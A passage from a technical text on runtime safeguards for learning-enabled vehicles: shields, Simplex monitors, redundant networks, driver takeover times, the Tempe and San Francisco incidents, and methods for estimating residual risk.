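In their other experiment, Nesti and colleagues used a coarser version of this speed limit on a wheeled rover that can reach 3 m/s. A neural network steered the rover along a laboratory corridor about 20 m long with two bends. A lidar used laser beams to measure the free distance ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. When an obstacle or wall came closer than a set distance, conventional software limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

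The researchers first drove the rover straight at an obstacle at nearly top speed, and the zones stopped it before contact. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the software ordered a stop within one lidar cycle of 0.1 s. In an ordinary run, the rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

The corridor is only about 2 m wide, and large side zones would have caused many unnecessary stops, so the researchers made the side zones smaller. They justified this partly on the grounds that the network could not command more than 1 m/s, which meant the side protection relied on an assumption about the component it was meant to guard against. They then simulated an attack by doubling the network's output. The rover weaved closer to the walls and the zones slowed it several times, but it finished without stopping. This result is encouraging, but they report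 only one such run, which doesn't establish that the side zones are large enough at 2 m/s.

### Shielding

Some rules concern the order of events more than distance and speed. For example, the yard vehicle must never stop across a fire exit, and after a collision it must not move until a worker has turned the key. A shield blocks any action that would break such a rule. Engineers usually write the rules in temporal logic, a notation with terms such as "always" and "until", so that a program can check them.

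To build a shield, engineers describe the yard as a finite number of situations, such as "vehicle before the exit, space beyond it occupied". A program then works backwards from the violations:

1. It marks every situation that breaks a rule.
2. It marks every other situation in which no available action would reliably keep the vehicle out of the marked ones.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds nothing more to mark.

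In operation, the shield blocks every action that could lead to a marked situation and lets the network choose among the rest. In the fire exit example, step 1 marks standing across the exit, and step 2 marks driving across it behind a stationary queue, because the vehicle would have to stop there. The shield therefore holds the vehicle back until there is room on the far side. A check limited to current rule violations would have let it drive on.

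The result depends on what the engineers assume about others in the yard. If another vehicle could pull into the free space at any moment, step 2 would mark every attempt to pass the exit, and the vehicle could never cross. The engineers would have to rule this out, perhaps with a traffic light, and the shield would then protect the exit only while drivers obeyed it. Descriptions with many vehicles and people also become too large to work through.

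In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest combining shielding with Simplex. A shield can reject a single bad action, while a more serious problem, such as a violated assumption, can trigger a switch to the safe controller. Developers can also use a shield while a network is learning by trial and reward, so that it does not have to cause accidents to learn to avoid them.

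### Redundant and diverse networks

Engineers often protect against hardware failure by installing a second unit, and they can do the same with networks. Suppose each network misses 1 percent of people and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of empty scenes. The table compares three arrangements. In the third column, a tenth of each network's misses affect all the networks at once, the same assumption as for the pair of valves earlier. False alarms are independent in every row.

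| Arrangement | People missed if misses are independent | People missed if a tenth are shared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Two networks, braking if either detects a person | 0.01% | 0.11% | 4% |
| Three networks, braking if at least two detect a person | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

A second network reduces misses by a factor of 100 if its errors are independent of the first's, but only by a factor of about nine if the two share a tenth of their misses. In the second case, adding more networks of the same kind would not reduce misses much further. The third network is still useful because it reduces false alarms.

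A claim that components fail independently needs evidence. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Networks' failures may be even less independent, since networks often learn from the same public images or, like the ensemble described earlier, from the same faulty labels.

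The networks are more likely to fail on different inputs if they use different sensors, training images and labelling rules. A thermal camera is unaffected by glare, though it may have trouble with a cold, wet rain cape. *Synergistic Simplex* favours different algorithms or sensors over copies, because copies share design faults. Engineers using the layered designs of Bloomfield and Rushby have to decide how much of the safety argument relies on this diversity. For the yard, they would have to test the networks on the same difficult images and count the shared misses.

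### Filters that depend on the network's perception

Suppose that, to save money, the engineers omit the scanner and the barrier function gets its distance from the camera network. A worker crouches 5 m ahead and the network misses them. The nearest object it detects is a wall 20 m away. At 4 m/s, the filter calculates h = 20 − 2 − 4 = 14 m and leaves the command unchanged. It would even permit 8 m/s. As with the earlier path check for self-driving cars, the calculation is correct, but the vehicle still hits the worker. A different γ or a formal proof of the filter would not prevent the collision.

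Simplex and shielding have the same weakness if their monitors use the network's output. *Synergistic Simplex* examines which learned outputs a safety layer can use without losing its guarantee. Its safety layer processes lidar data with a conventional algorithm, which is certain to detect any object at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee doesn't cover low, distant objects, so the formula also sets a maximum safe speed.

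The paper proves that the safety layer must not use any output that the monitored detector also depends on. Suppose a program in the yard vehicle outlines the lane in each image, and the network looks for people only inside that outline. If the scanner's software also ignored everything outside it, one wrong outline could cause both the network and the scanner to miss a worker.

The safety layer may use outputs that neither feed into the detector nor come from it. In the experiments, these were the lane boundaries. Without them, the safety layer brakes for anything close to the car, including objects in the next lane. The researchers tested three arrangements in a driving simulator, running each one ten times per obstacle position. To imitate a missed detection, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road.

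| Arrangement | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With a safety layer that ignores lanes | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a safety layer that uses lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lidar layer prevented every collision with the obstacle in the car's lane, and the lane information removed most of the needless stops. The completion figures are based on a strict criterion, because each run ended when the car stopped completely, although a real car could have driven on. The tests covered only stationary obstacles and working sensors.

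The paper calls lane detection independent, but only in the sense that it and obstacle detection pass no information to each other. In this test, one learned driving model produced both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same sensor data, so low sun could still cause errors in both. The paper's guarantee covers only cases in which the lane boundaries are correct.

The paper's formulas also cover the case in which the lane and obstacle outputs are both wrong. Suppose a lane error alone leads to an unsafe action with a probability of 0.3, a missed obstacle does so with a probability of 0.9 if the safety layer doesn't intervene, and a lane error misleads a layer that uses lanes half the time. The probability of an unsafe action is then 0.93 without a safety layer, 0.30 with a layer that ignores lanes and about 0.62 with one that uses them. The paper describes the additional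 risk from using lanes as marginal, but in this invented example the probability of an unsafe action roughly doubles. Engineers need to know how often the two outputs fail together before they accept that risk.

The rover's safety software used no learned perception, which avoided the problem of a shared network. But the rover's steering network used the same lidar distances that the safety software checked, so a faulty lidar could have misled both.

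### Commands that are safe for the vehicle but wrong for the task

Even with correct information, a safeguard protects only against the dangers its engineers described. A command can keep a vehicle clear of every obstacle and still send it into a closed area or along a route it doesn't have enough fuel to finish. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected such commands into a highway simulation where the car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal within a budget.

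Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its task. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. Each method faced the same 108 runs:

| Method | Tasks completed | Task faults detected | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
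| Monitor for driving safety and the task | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The ordinary Simplex monitor detected none of the task faults because it was not designed to. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a learned controller completed 28 percent of its tasks on its own and 75 percent with the new monitor.

The length of the look-ahead also affected the results here. With one step, the monitor raised the success rate to only 52 percent because it reacted too late. Four steps raised it to 72 percent, and eight steps hardly improved on that. In runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1 and 11 percent of acceptable commands, with no clear trend as the look-ahead grew.

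Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs in which the task failed despite the monitor. The fallback intervened in all of them, but the car still became unsafe in 24. Most of these failures occurred in dense traffic, where slowing down in the lane was not enough. A better fallback would therefore have helped more than a better detector.

For the yard vehicle, the restricted zones could include the area in front of each fire exit and any lane where people are unloading a lorry. The people who run the yard have to supply the list, because if the network inferred the zones from camera images, the monitor would again depend on the component it checks.

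### Conservative limits and repeated switching

A cautious boundary interferes with normal operation. The safety layer that ignored lanes prevented nine out of ten cars from finishing their route. Engineers can enlarge the permitted region by calculating it more accurately or by taking current conditions into account. Jäger and colleagues did both. Their monitor, for example, accounted only for the path curvatures that the robot was about to meet.

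They also gave the robot two safe controllers, a slower one that could recover from more positions and a faster one that shortened the recovery. In the idealised simulation, having both gave a small gain: the main controller could drift 0.44 m from the path on average before a switch, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower controller and 0.39 m with only the faster one. On the real robot with a look-ahead of 0.5 s, all three violations happened when both controllers were available, and each additional fallback adds another switch that can go wrong.

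Repeated switching can be a problem even if every switch is safe. Near the boundary of a safety filter, small measurement errors can turn the correction on and off many times a second. The vehicle then jerks, and the brakes wear out. A gap between the two switching thresholds, like the one for the pendulum, usually prevents this in a Simplex system. Jäger and colleagues found that the size of the gap made little difference for their robot, probably because its recoverable region was large.

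Blending avoids abrupt switches by mixing the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 − σ)u_network + σu_safe,

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as the vehicle approaches the boundary. But two sensible commands can produce a dangerous average. If the network steers left around a pillar and the safe controller steers right, a value of σ near one half sends the vehicle straight into it. This makes blending hard to verify. For the yard vehicle it would be reasonable to blend braking forces, which all act in the same direction, but not steering.

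### End-to-end and foundation-model controllers

Safeguards are easier to add when the driving software consists of separate parts. The learned driver in the *Synergistic Simplex* tests was an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. The researchers could read some of its intermediate results, such as the lane boundaries, but they could not make it plan around an obstacle it had missed, so the safety layer could only brake.

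They tested the alternative in another simulator, with a planner that accepts such constraints. The safety layer reported the missed obstacle to the planner, requested a new path and checked it before letting the car follow it. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs, provided that the planner changed lanes early enough. If the planner does not use the information or responds too late, the safety layer brakes as before, so the guarantee still holds.

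Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data for many tasks, add another difficulty because people can give them open-ended instructions. If the yard supervisor tells the vehicle to put a crate "somewhere out of the way", the speed limit and the scanner still prevent collisions, and a shield can keep the crate away from the fire exits. But no formula defines "out of the way", so the crate may end up in front of a first-aid cabinet that nobody had listed as a place to keep clear.

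Zheng and colleagues recommend separating a model's capability from its authority, so that it can propose anything but its proposals take effect only while a monitor confirms the necessary conditions. They would have the system maintain an explicit record of the objects around it, their positions and the uncertainty of each entry, so that those conditions can be checked. If the system can't identify an object, it should record it as "unknown" instead of guessing.

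Such a description would let engineers write rules about cabinets and exits. However, neural networks would still have to fill it in from camera images, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into it. The monitor therefore could not protect a cabinet that the networks failed to detect. The paper sets out a research agenda and contains no experiments, so it gives no figures for how well this would work.

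The yard engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by giving the model less to decide. They could list approved places for crates, let the model choose one, and leave the driving to software that responds to the scanner and keeps to the speed limit. If none of the places fits the instruction, the vehicle can stop somewhere out of the way and call the remote operator.

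## Handing control to a person

A remote operator watching the yard vehicle's camera picture might need 3 s to get the brakes working after somebody steps into the lane. At 4 m/s, the vehicle travels 12 m in that time and another 4 m while it brakes. It would reach a person 6 m ahead in 1.5 s and hit them at full speed while the operator was still reacting. By the stopping-distance formula, the operator could stop the vehicle within 6 m only if it was travelling at about 1.7 m/s or less.

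The same operator is much more useful once the vehicle has stopped. If it is blocking a fire exit, the specification allows 60 s to move it, so a delay of 3 s hardly matters.

### From noticing to acting

The operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. An invented breakdown of the 3 s shows how each step can fail:

| Step | Time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
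| The picture reaches the operator's screen | 0.3 s | The radio link delays or drops it |
| The operator notices the person | 0.8 s | The operator is looking at another vehicle |
| The operator understands the situation | 0.7 s | A crouching worker looks like a pallet on the screen |
| The operator decides to stop the vehicle | 0.5 s | The operator expects it to brake by itself |
| The operator presses the button and the brakes take effect | 0.7 s | The button controls a different vehicle |

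When a car hands control to its driver, the time the driver needs to work out what to do seems to vary more between scenarios than the time needed to get hands and feet ready. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which this physical preparation time barely changed. Drivers can therefore have their hands on the wheel before they know what to do.

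### Driver, supervisor and remote operator

A driver or pilot on board has the best information because they can see outside and feel the vehicle move. They also sit at the controls and have only one vehicle to look after. They are weakest at noticing problems, especially after hours without one. A driver may then have a few seconds to recover, while the pilot of an airliner at cruising altitude often has longer.

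A supervisor who approves decisions has more time, provided that the machine can wait safely for the answer, but may still make the wrong decision. In the earlier yard monitor example, 170 of the 2,166 alarms were for real errors. A supervisor who had to approve driving on after each alarm and always pressed "approve" would be right 92 percent of the time but would let all 170 errors through. Manheim and Homewood point out that people can also miss mistakes because they lack the understanding to recognise a particular kind of failure. Some laws require human oversight anyway, as the section on approval and monitoring describes.

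A remote operator responsible for several vehicles usually joins after a problem has started. They have to find out where the affected vehicle is and what it was doing, over a link that may fail. They may also be busy with another vehicle.

### How long drivers take

The largest body of evidence concerns drivers on board. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all done in driving simulators. It defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

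The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, each for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. Liang and colleagues report an overall mean of 2.72 s and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 s. The slowest group had received a request with a 60 s countdown, so those drivers had little reason to hurry. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe also found that drivers took longer when they had more time. Drivers who had 3 s to take over took 1.14 s on average, and those who had 7 s took 3.04 s. Takeover times therefore depend partly on how fast drivers think they need to be.

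Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

Engineers also need to know how far individual drivers depart from the mean. These examples come from three experiments that Liang and colleagues summarise:

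| Drivers and situation | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task, urgent, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Young, no other task, urgent, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| All ages, watching a video, urgent, visual request | 2.42 s | 1.09 s |
| Young, reading, not urgent | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Old, reading, not urgent | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow drivers. If the times of the young readers followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, half would take over within about 3.2 s, but one in 20 would need more than 7 s and about one in 125 more than 10 s. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the standard deviation rise together, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times more variable.

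Real cars may give different results. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, which took an average of only 1.14 s. Test drivers who are paid to watch the road may well react faster than ordinary owners, so this figure is a poor guide to how quickly a driver who is allowed to read would take over.

A driver can take over quickly but badly. Many studies record the takeover time once the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10 percent, even if the driver has steered the wrong way. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the meta-analysis measured how long takeovers took, not how well drivers performed them. They add that collisions are outliers in the distribution, so an average gives little information about them.

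### The 10-second rule for cars

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally means stopping. It must wait at least 10 s after the start of the request before beginning the manoeuvre, unless the car or its automated system has a severe failure.

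The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 m in 10 s. A later amendment allows up to 130 km/h, at which a car covers 361 m in the same time. If the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 m to stop, for a total of 524 m. The radar on the Uber car in Tempe had a range of at most 180 m.

A car can warn the driver 10 s before a motorway exit, because the exit is on its map, but it usually cannot give that much warning of a tyre lying in the lane. The automated system has to keep driving safely during those 10 s, and the regulation requires it to respond to an imminent collision itself. The driver is therefore a fallback only for problems that the car can predict 10 s ahead or handle safely for that long.

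Ten seconds seems a reasonable minimum for a driver who is awake. According to Zhang and colleagues, one earlier review considered less than 7 s insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 s adequate. In the log-normal example, one driver in 125 would still be too slow, so the car needs to be able to stop on its own.

In their review, Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need to take over, but get worse when they have far too much. A driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early request for a false alarm. They therefore favour a time limit that adapts to the driver and the situation by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. This could suit drivers who are slow to take over better than a fixed limit, but it relies on another estimate that can be wrong.

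### Vigilance and the Tempe collision

Takeover experiments usually begin with a signal. If the automation does not detect its own mistake, it sends no signal, and the person must already be watching to catch the mistake.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reviews evidence of "automation complacency", a decline in how well people monitor a system they have come to rely on. Researchers and investigators have found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People also detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so improving the automation may make people worse at monitoring it.

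The Uber car had a paid operator in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. This table combines the car's data with the video of the operator:

| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
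| 3.9 s | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian is in plain view ahead | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 s, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | The car is travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Begins to steer |

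Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause hard braking. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second, while the car travelled almost 19 m. Even the fastest group in the meta-analysis took 0.69 s on average to take control, so an alert 0.2 s before impact came too late to help.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the average takeover time of drivers who do get a signal falls within this range, so with only 2 s, some attentive operators would also have been too late.

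The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed. Uber had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one, who then had to look away from the road at times to enter notes on a tablet.

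After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts operators when they look away for several seconds. The system would probably have alerted the operator in Tempe, who had earlier looked down for 26.5 s without a break on the same stretch of road. It would help less with an operator who looks at the road while thinking about something else. Uber also phased out the braking delay and left the manufacturer's emergency braking switched on, and neither change depends on the operator's attention.

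### Black ice

The Bureau of Indian Standards text treats the level of automation and control as a property that affects the risk of an AI system. More human control does not always mean less risk, because a takeover can itself create danger, for example when a driver has to take control of a car on black ice.

Suppose a car driving itself at 80 km/h on a straight, icy road detects that its tyres have almost no grip and prompts the driver to take over. The driver looks up from a book, assumes that something is in the way, and brakes or steers sharply. If the ice allows an acceleration of only 1 m/s² in any direction, a swerve that needs 2 m/s² sends the car into a skid, though the same swerve would be harmless on a dry road. Liang and colleagues report that short time limits can make drivers overreact.

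If the automation had held the wheel straight and slowed very gently, the car would probably have stayed on the road. Stopping at 1 m/s² would have taken about 250 m, so braking this gently would not have stopped the car in time if a queue of traffic had been 100 m ahead. The driver could not have stopped in time either.

The engineers therefore have to compare the risk of handing over control with the risk of leaving the automation in control. On ice, the automation should keep control until the car is slow or has grip again, and tell the driver what is wrong before asking them to do anything. Avoiding the situation is better still, as the yard supervisor does by keeping the vehicle in the depot when frost is likely.

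### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so when they are uncertain they can send a question to a remote human assistant. They treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send the assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the reply.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the effects in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic lights failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

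The filing counts 829 Waymo vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

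The city's account is less favourable. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 hearing, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The filing gives 829, and the authority may have counted stops instead of cars. The summary also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

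The emergency hotline was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some stranded cars were also blocking one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that somebody may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

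Standing still was the safe state for each car considered alone. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That description seems fair, because Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and was still using them with a much larger fleet.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Sending fewer requests should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Judging whether that makes the cars less safe would require knowing how often the assistants had refused a request.

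An earthquake could be worse than the December power outage because it could also cut the radio link. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had already affected mobile networks. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

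### How many vehicles one operator can serve

Suppose the yard has 50 vehicles, each asks for help twice in an eight-hour shift, and every request takes the operator 2 minutes. The operator then gets 12.5 requests an hour, which take 25 minutes to handle, so one operator seems more than enough. If the requests arrive at random, the average wait is about 43 seconds.

Even this is too long if a vehicle is blocking a fire exit during an alarm. The operator's software should therefore put blocked exits first and let the operator interrupt less urgent work.

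If the first snow of the year stops all 50 vehicles at once, the operator still needs 2 minutes for each, so the last vehicle waits 98 minutes. A second operator would reduce this to 48 minutes. The calculation for an ordinary day fails here because it relies on the requests being independent, and these all have the same cause.

The engineers can't staff the yard for every such event, so they need to limit the consequences when nobody answers. A vehicle that predicts it will need help could stop before a fire exit instead of across it. If five vehicles request help for the same reason within a minute, the control room could send the others to the depot while they can still drive. Both measures have to work without the radio link.

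### What a person can catch

Even if all of this is true, there is still a good case for human oversight. A technical monitor checks only for what its engineers thought of. An operator watching a video of the yard can recognise situations nobody wrote a rule for, such as a mechanic's legs under a trailer when the network's labels exclude him, a crate blocking the first-aid cabinet, or a visiting school class.

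Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can provide effective control, but only if engineers design the system for it and can give a substantive argument that it works. The person must be able to understand the situation and exercise judgement quickly enough. For the yard, this leads to several requirements:

- The vehicle stays safe without help for as long as a slow operator needs, not just an average one.
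- The operator sees the original video and the scanner's distances as well as the network's conclusions. In low sun, the operator also needs a second camera or a worker on the spot, because the glare affects the person and the network alike.
- The operator has the authority to keep a vehicle waiting, and nobody penalises them for the lost time.
- The operator has few enough vehicles to follow what each is doing, and regular breaks.
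- If the operator does not answer, the vehicle has a safe place to wait.

The scanner still has to protect anyone who steps in front of a moving vehicle, because no operator can meet the first requirement there.

Engineers can test how well operators catch errors by occasionally inserting a recorded error into their normal work while the real vehicle stands still. If operators find 80 of 100 such errors, they reduce errors of that kind by a factor of five at best. The true factor may be lower, because people who know a test may come at any time probably pay more attention than they otherwise would.

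## Calculating the remaining risk and the evidence it needs

Whether an operator who catches four in five errors makes the vehicle safe enough depends on how often errors occur and what else can stop them. Engineers can combine these rates in a short formula, but finding trustworthy values for it is much harder. When failure rates are very low, engineers cannot get those values from testing alone.

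### From a wrong output to an injury

Suppose first that the yard vehicle has no scanner. The network judges what is ahead, a monitor checks the output, and after an alarm conventional software applies the brakes as the fallback. The engineers need three rates:

- p is the share of encounters in which the network is wrong.
- m is the share of those errors that the monitor misses.
- b is the share of caught errors in which the fallback still fails to prevent harm.

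An error causes harm if the monitor misses it, or if the monitor catches it and the fallback fails. The harm per encounter is therefore

p(m + (1 − m)b).

The earlier monitor example had p = 0.002 and m = 0.15. With b = 0.01, the result is 0.002 × 0.1585, or about 0.00032. At 100 encounters per shift and 500 shifts a year, one vehicle would injure someone about 16 times a year if every uncaught error caused an injury. The actual rate would be lower because many people would step aside, but even a hundredth of the calculated rate would mean about eight injuries a year in a fleet of 50.

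Nearly all of this risk comes from errors the monitor misses. A perfect fallback would lower the risk only to 0.00030, while halving the monitor's misses would lower it to 0.00017. The estimate of m is also uncertain because it comes from only 200 errors, of which the monitor missed 30. At 95 percent confidence, the true share could be as high as 20 percent, which would raise the risk to 0.00042.

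The remaining risk also depends on the operating conditions. If a fifth of the errors arise in unfamiliar conditions, where the monitor misses 60 percent of them instead of 15 percent, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the harm per encounter rises to about 0.00050.

Unnecessary interventions add to the remaining risk. If the monitor rejects 2 percent of correct outputs and each needless stop has a 0.001 chance of causing harm, for instance through a falling crate, they add about 0.00002. Though small, this contribution affects the choice of threshold. The strictest setting in the earlier table rejects 10 percent of correct outputs and misses only 3.5 percent of errors. In familiar conditions, it would reduce the total from 0.00034 to 0.00019. If a needless stop were ten times as dangerous, the same setting would roughly double the total, from 0.0005 to 0.0011.

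### Errors that occur together

The engineers must measure m on the network's own errors. If they measure it on ordinary images, they will probably underestimate it, because whatever confuses the network may also confuse the monitor.

Suppose the monitor is a second network, and each network misses 1 percent of people. Both do well in most encounters and badly in a few, such as those at dusk:

| Encounters | Share of all encounters | Missed by each network | Missed by both |
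|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 10% | 9.1% | 0.83% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 0.083% |

Multiplying the two averages would give 0.01 percent, about an eighth of the true figure. This happens even though the networks fail independently within each row. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for the probability that both fail:

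p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average failure rates and θ₁ and θ₂ are the failure rates for a particular kind of encounter. The covariance is positive when both channels find the same encounters hard. It can be negative if one does well where the other does badly, as a thermal camera might in glare. Engineers cannot work it out from the two averages, so they have to know how often both channels fail together.

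### A complex channel and a simple one

Multiplication is sometimes justified. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate this with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this software was free of faults, so the main system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup system is hard-wired and so simple that its engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

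Let a be the probability that the complex main system fails on a given demand, and let q be the probability that the simple backup is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. Both systems then fail exactly when the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Imperfection is a fixed property of the backup's design, so for given values of a and q, a failure of the main system on one demand does not make imperfection more likely. The probability that both fail is therefore at most a × q, without a covariance term.

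An assessor's doubts about the two systems may still be connected. If the main system fails in testing because somebody misunderstood a safety requirement, the backup may contain the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both:

C + a × q.

With C = 10⁻⁵, a = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of this is C, so improving either system can at most halve the total. British guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends that assessors never claim less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes.

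One such cause affected an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system let whichever it rated healthier send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one rated healthier could not send any. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

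In the yard, the network with its monitor is the complex channel, and the scanner with its stop circuit is the simple one. With a = 0.0005 and q = 0.01, the product is five in a million per encounter, or 0.25 collisions per vehicle per year. That average is misleading because scanner design faults will cause no collisions if the design is sound, but about 25 per vehicle per year if it is so flawed that the scanner fails whenever the network does. For a machine with so many encounters, q is more informative because it is an upper bound on the chance that such a collision ever happens. The engineers must add the scanner's random hardware failures separately.

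Littlewood and Rushby also cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" for claims that come with confidence levels. If engineers are 95 percent confident that a is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85 percent confident that the system fails on fewer than one in 100 million demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider some doubt of this kind inevitable. If the system always fails when the claim is false, the 15 percent doubt outweighs the claim, and the probability of failure on the next demand is about 0.15.

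### What failure-free testing can support

The engineers could instead test the complete system and count failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). This drops to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so after 3/r failure-free encounters the engineers can claim a rate below r with 95 percent confidence. This means that if the rate were r or higher, they would have had at most a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that this is different from a 95 percent probability that the rate is below r.

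| Claim | Failure-free testing needed | Time for 50 yard vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| At most one failure in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 encounters | 6 shifts |
| At most one in 1 million encounters | 3 million encounters | 14 months |
| At most one in 1 million hours | 3 million hours | 15 years |
| At most one in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 150 years |
| At most one in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 15,000 years |

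Littlewood and Rushby call testing like that in the first row valid only if each kind of case is as common in the test as in operation, and if the testers can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. The row's six shifts in June don't meet the first condition because they include no rain capes or snow. A single failure would also raise the row's requirement from 30,000 encounters to about 47,000.

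According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for safety validation at SIL 4, but part 7 states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### The case against relying on tests

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure. By their calculation, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

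t₀/(t₀ + t).

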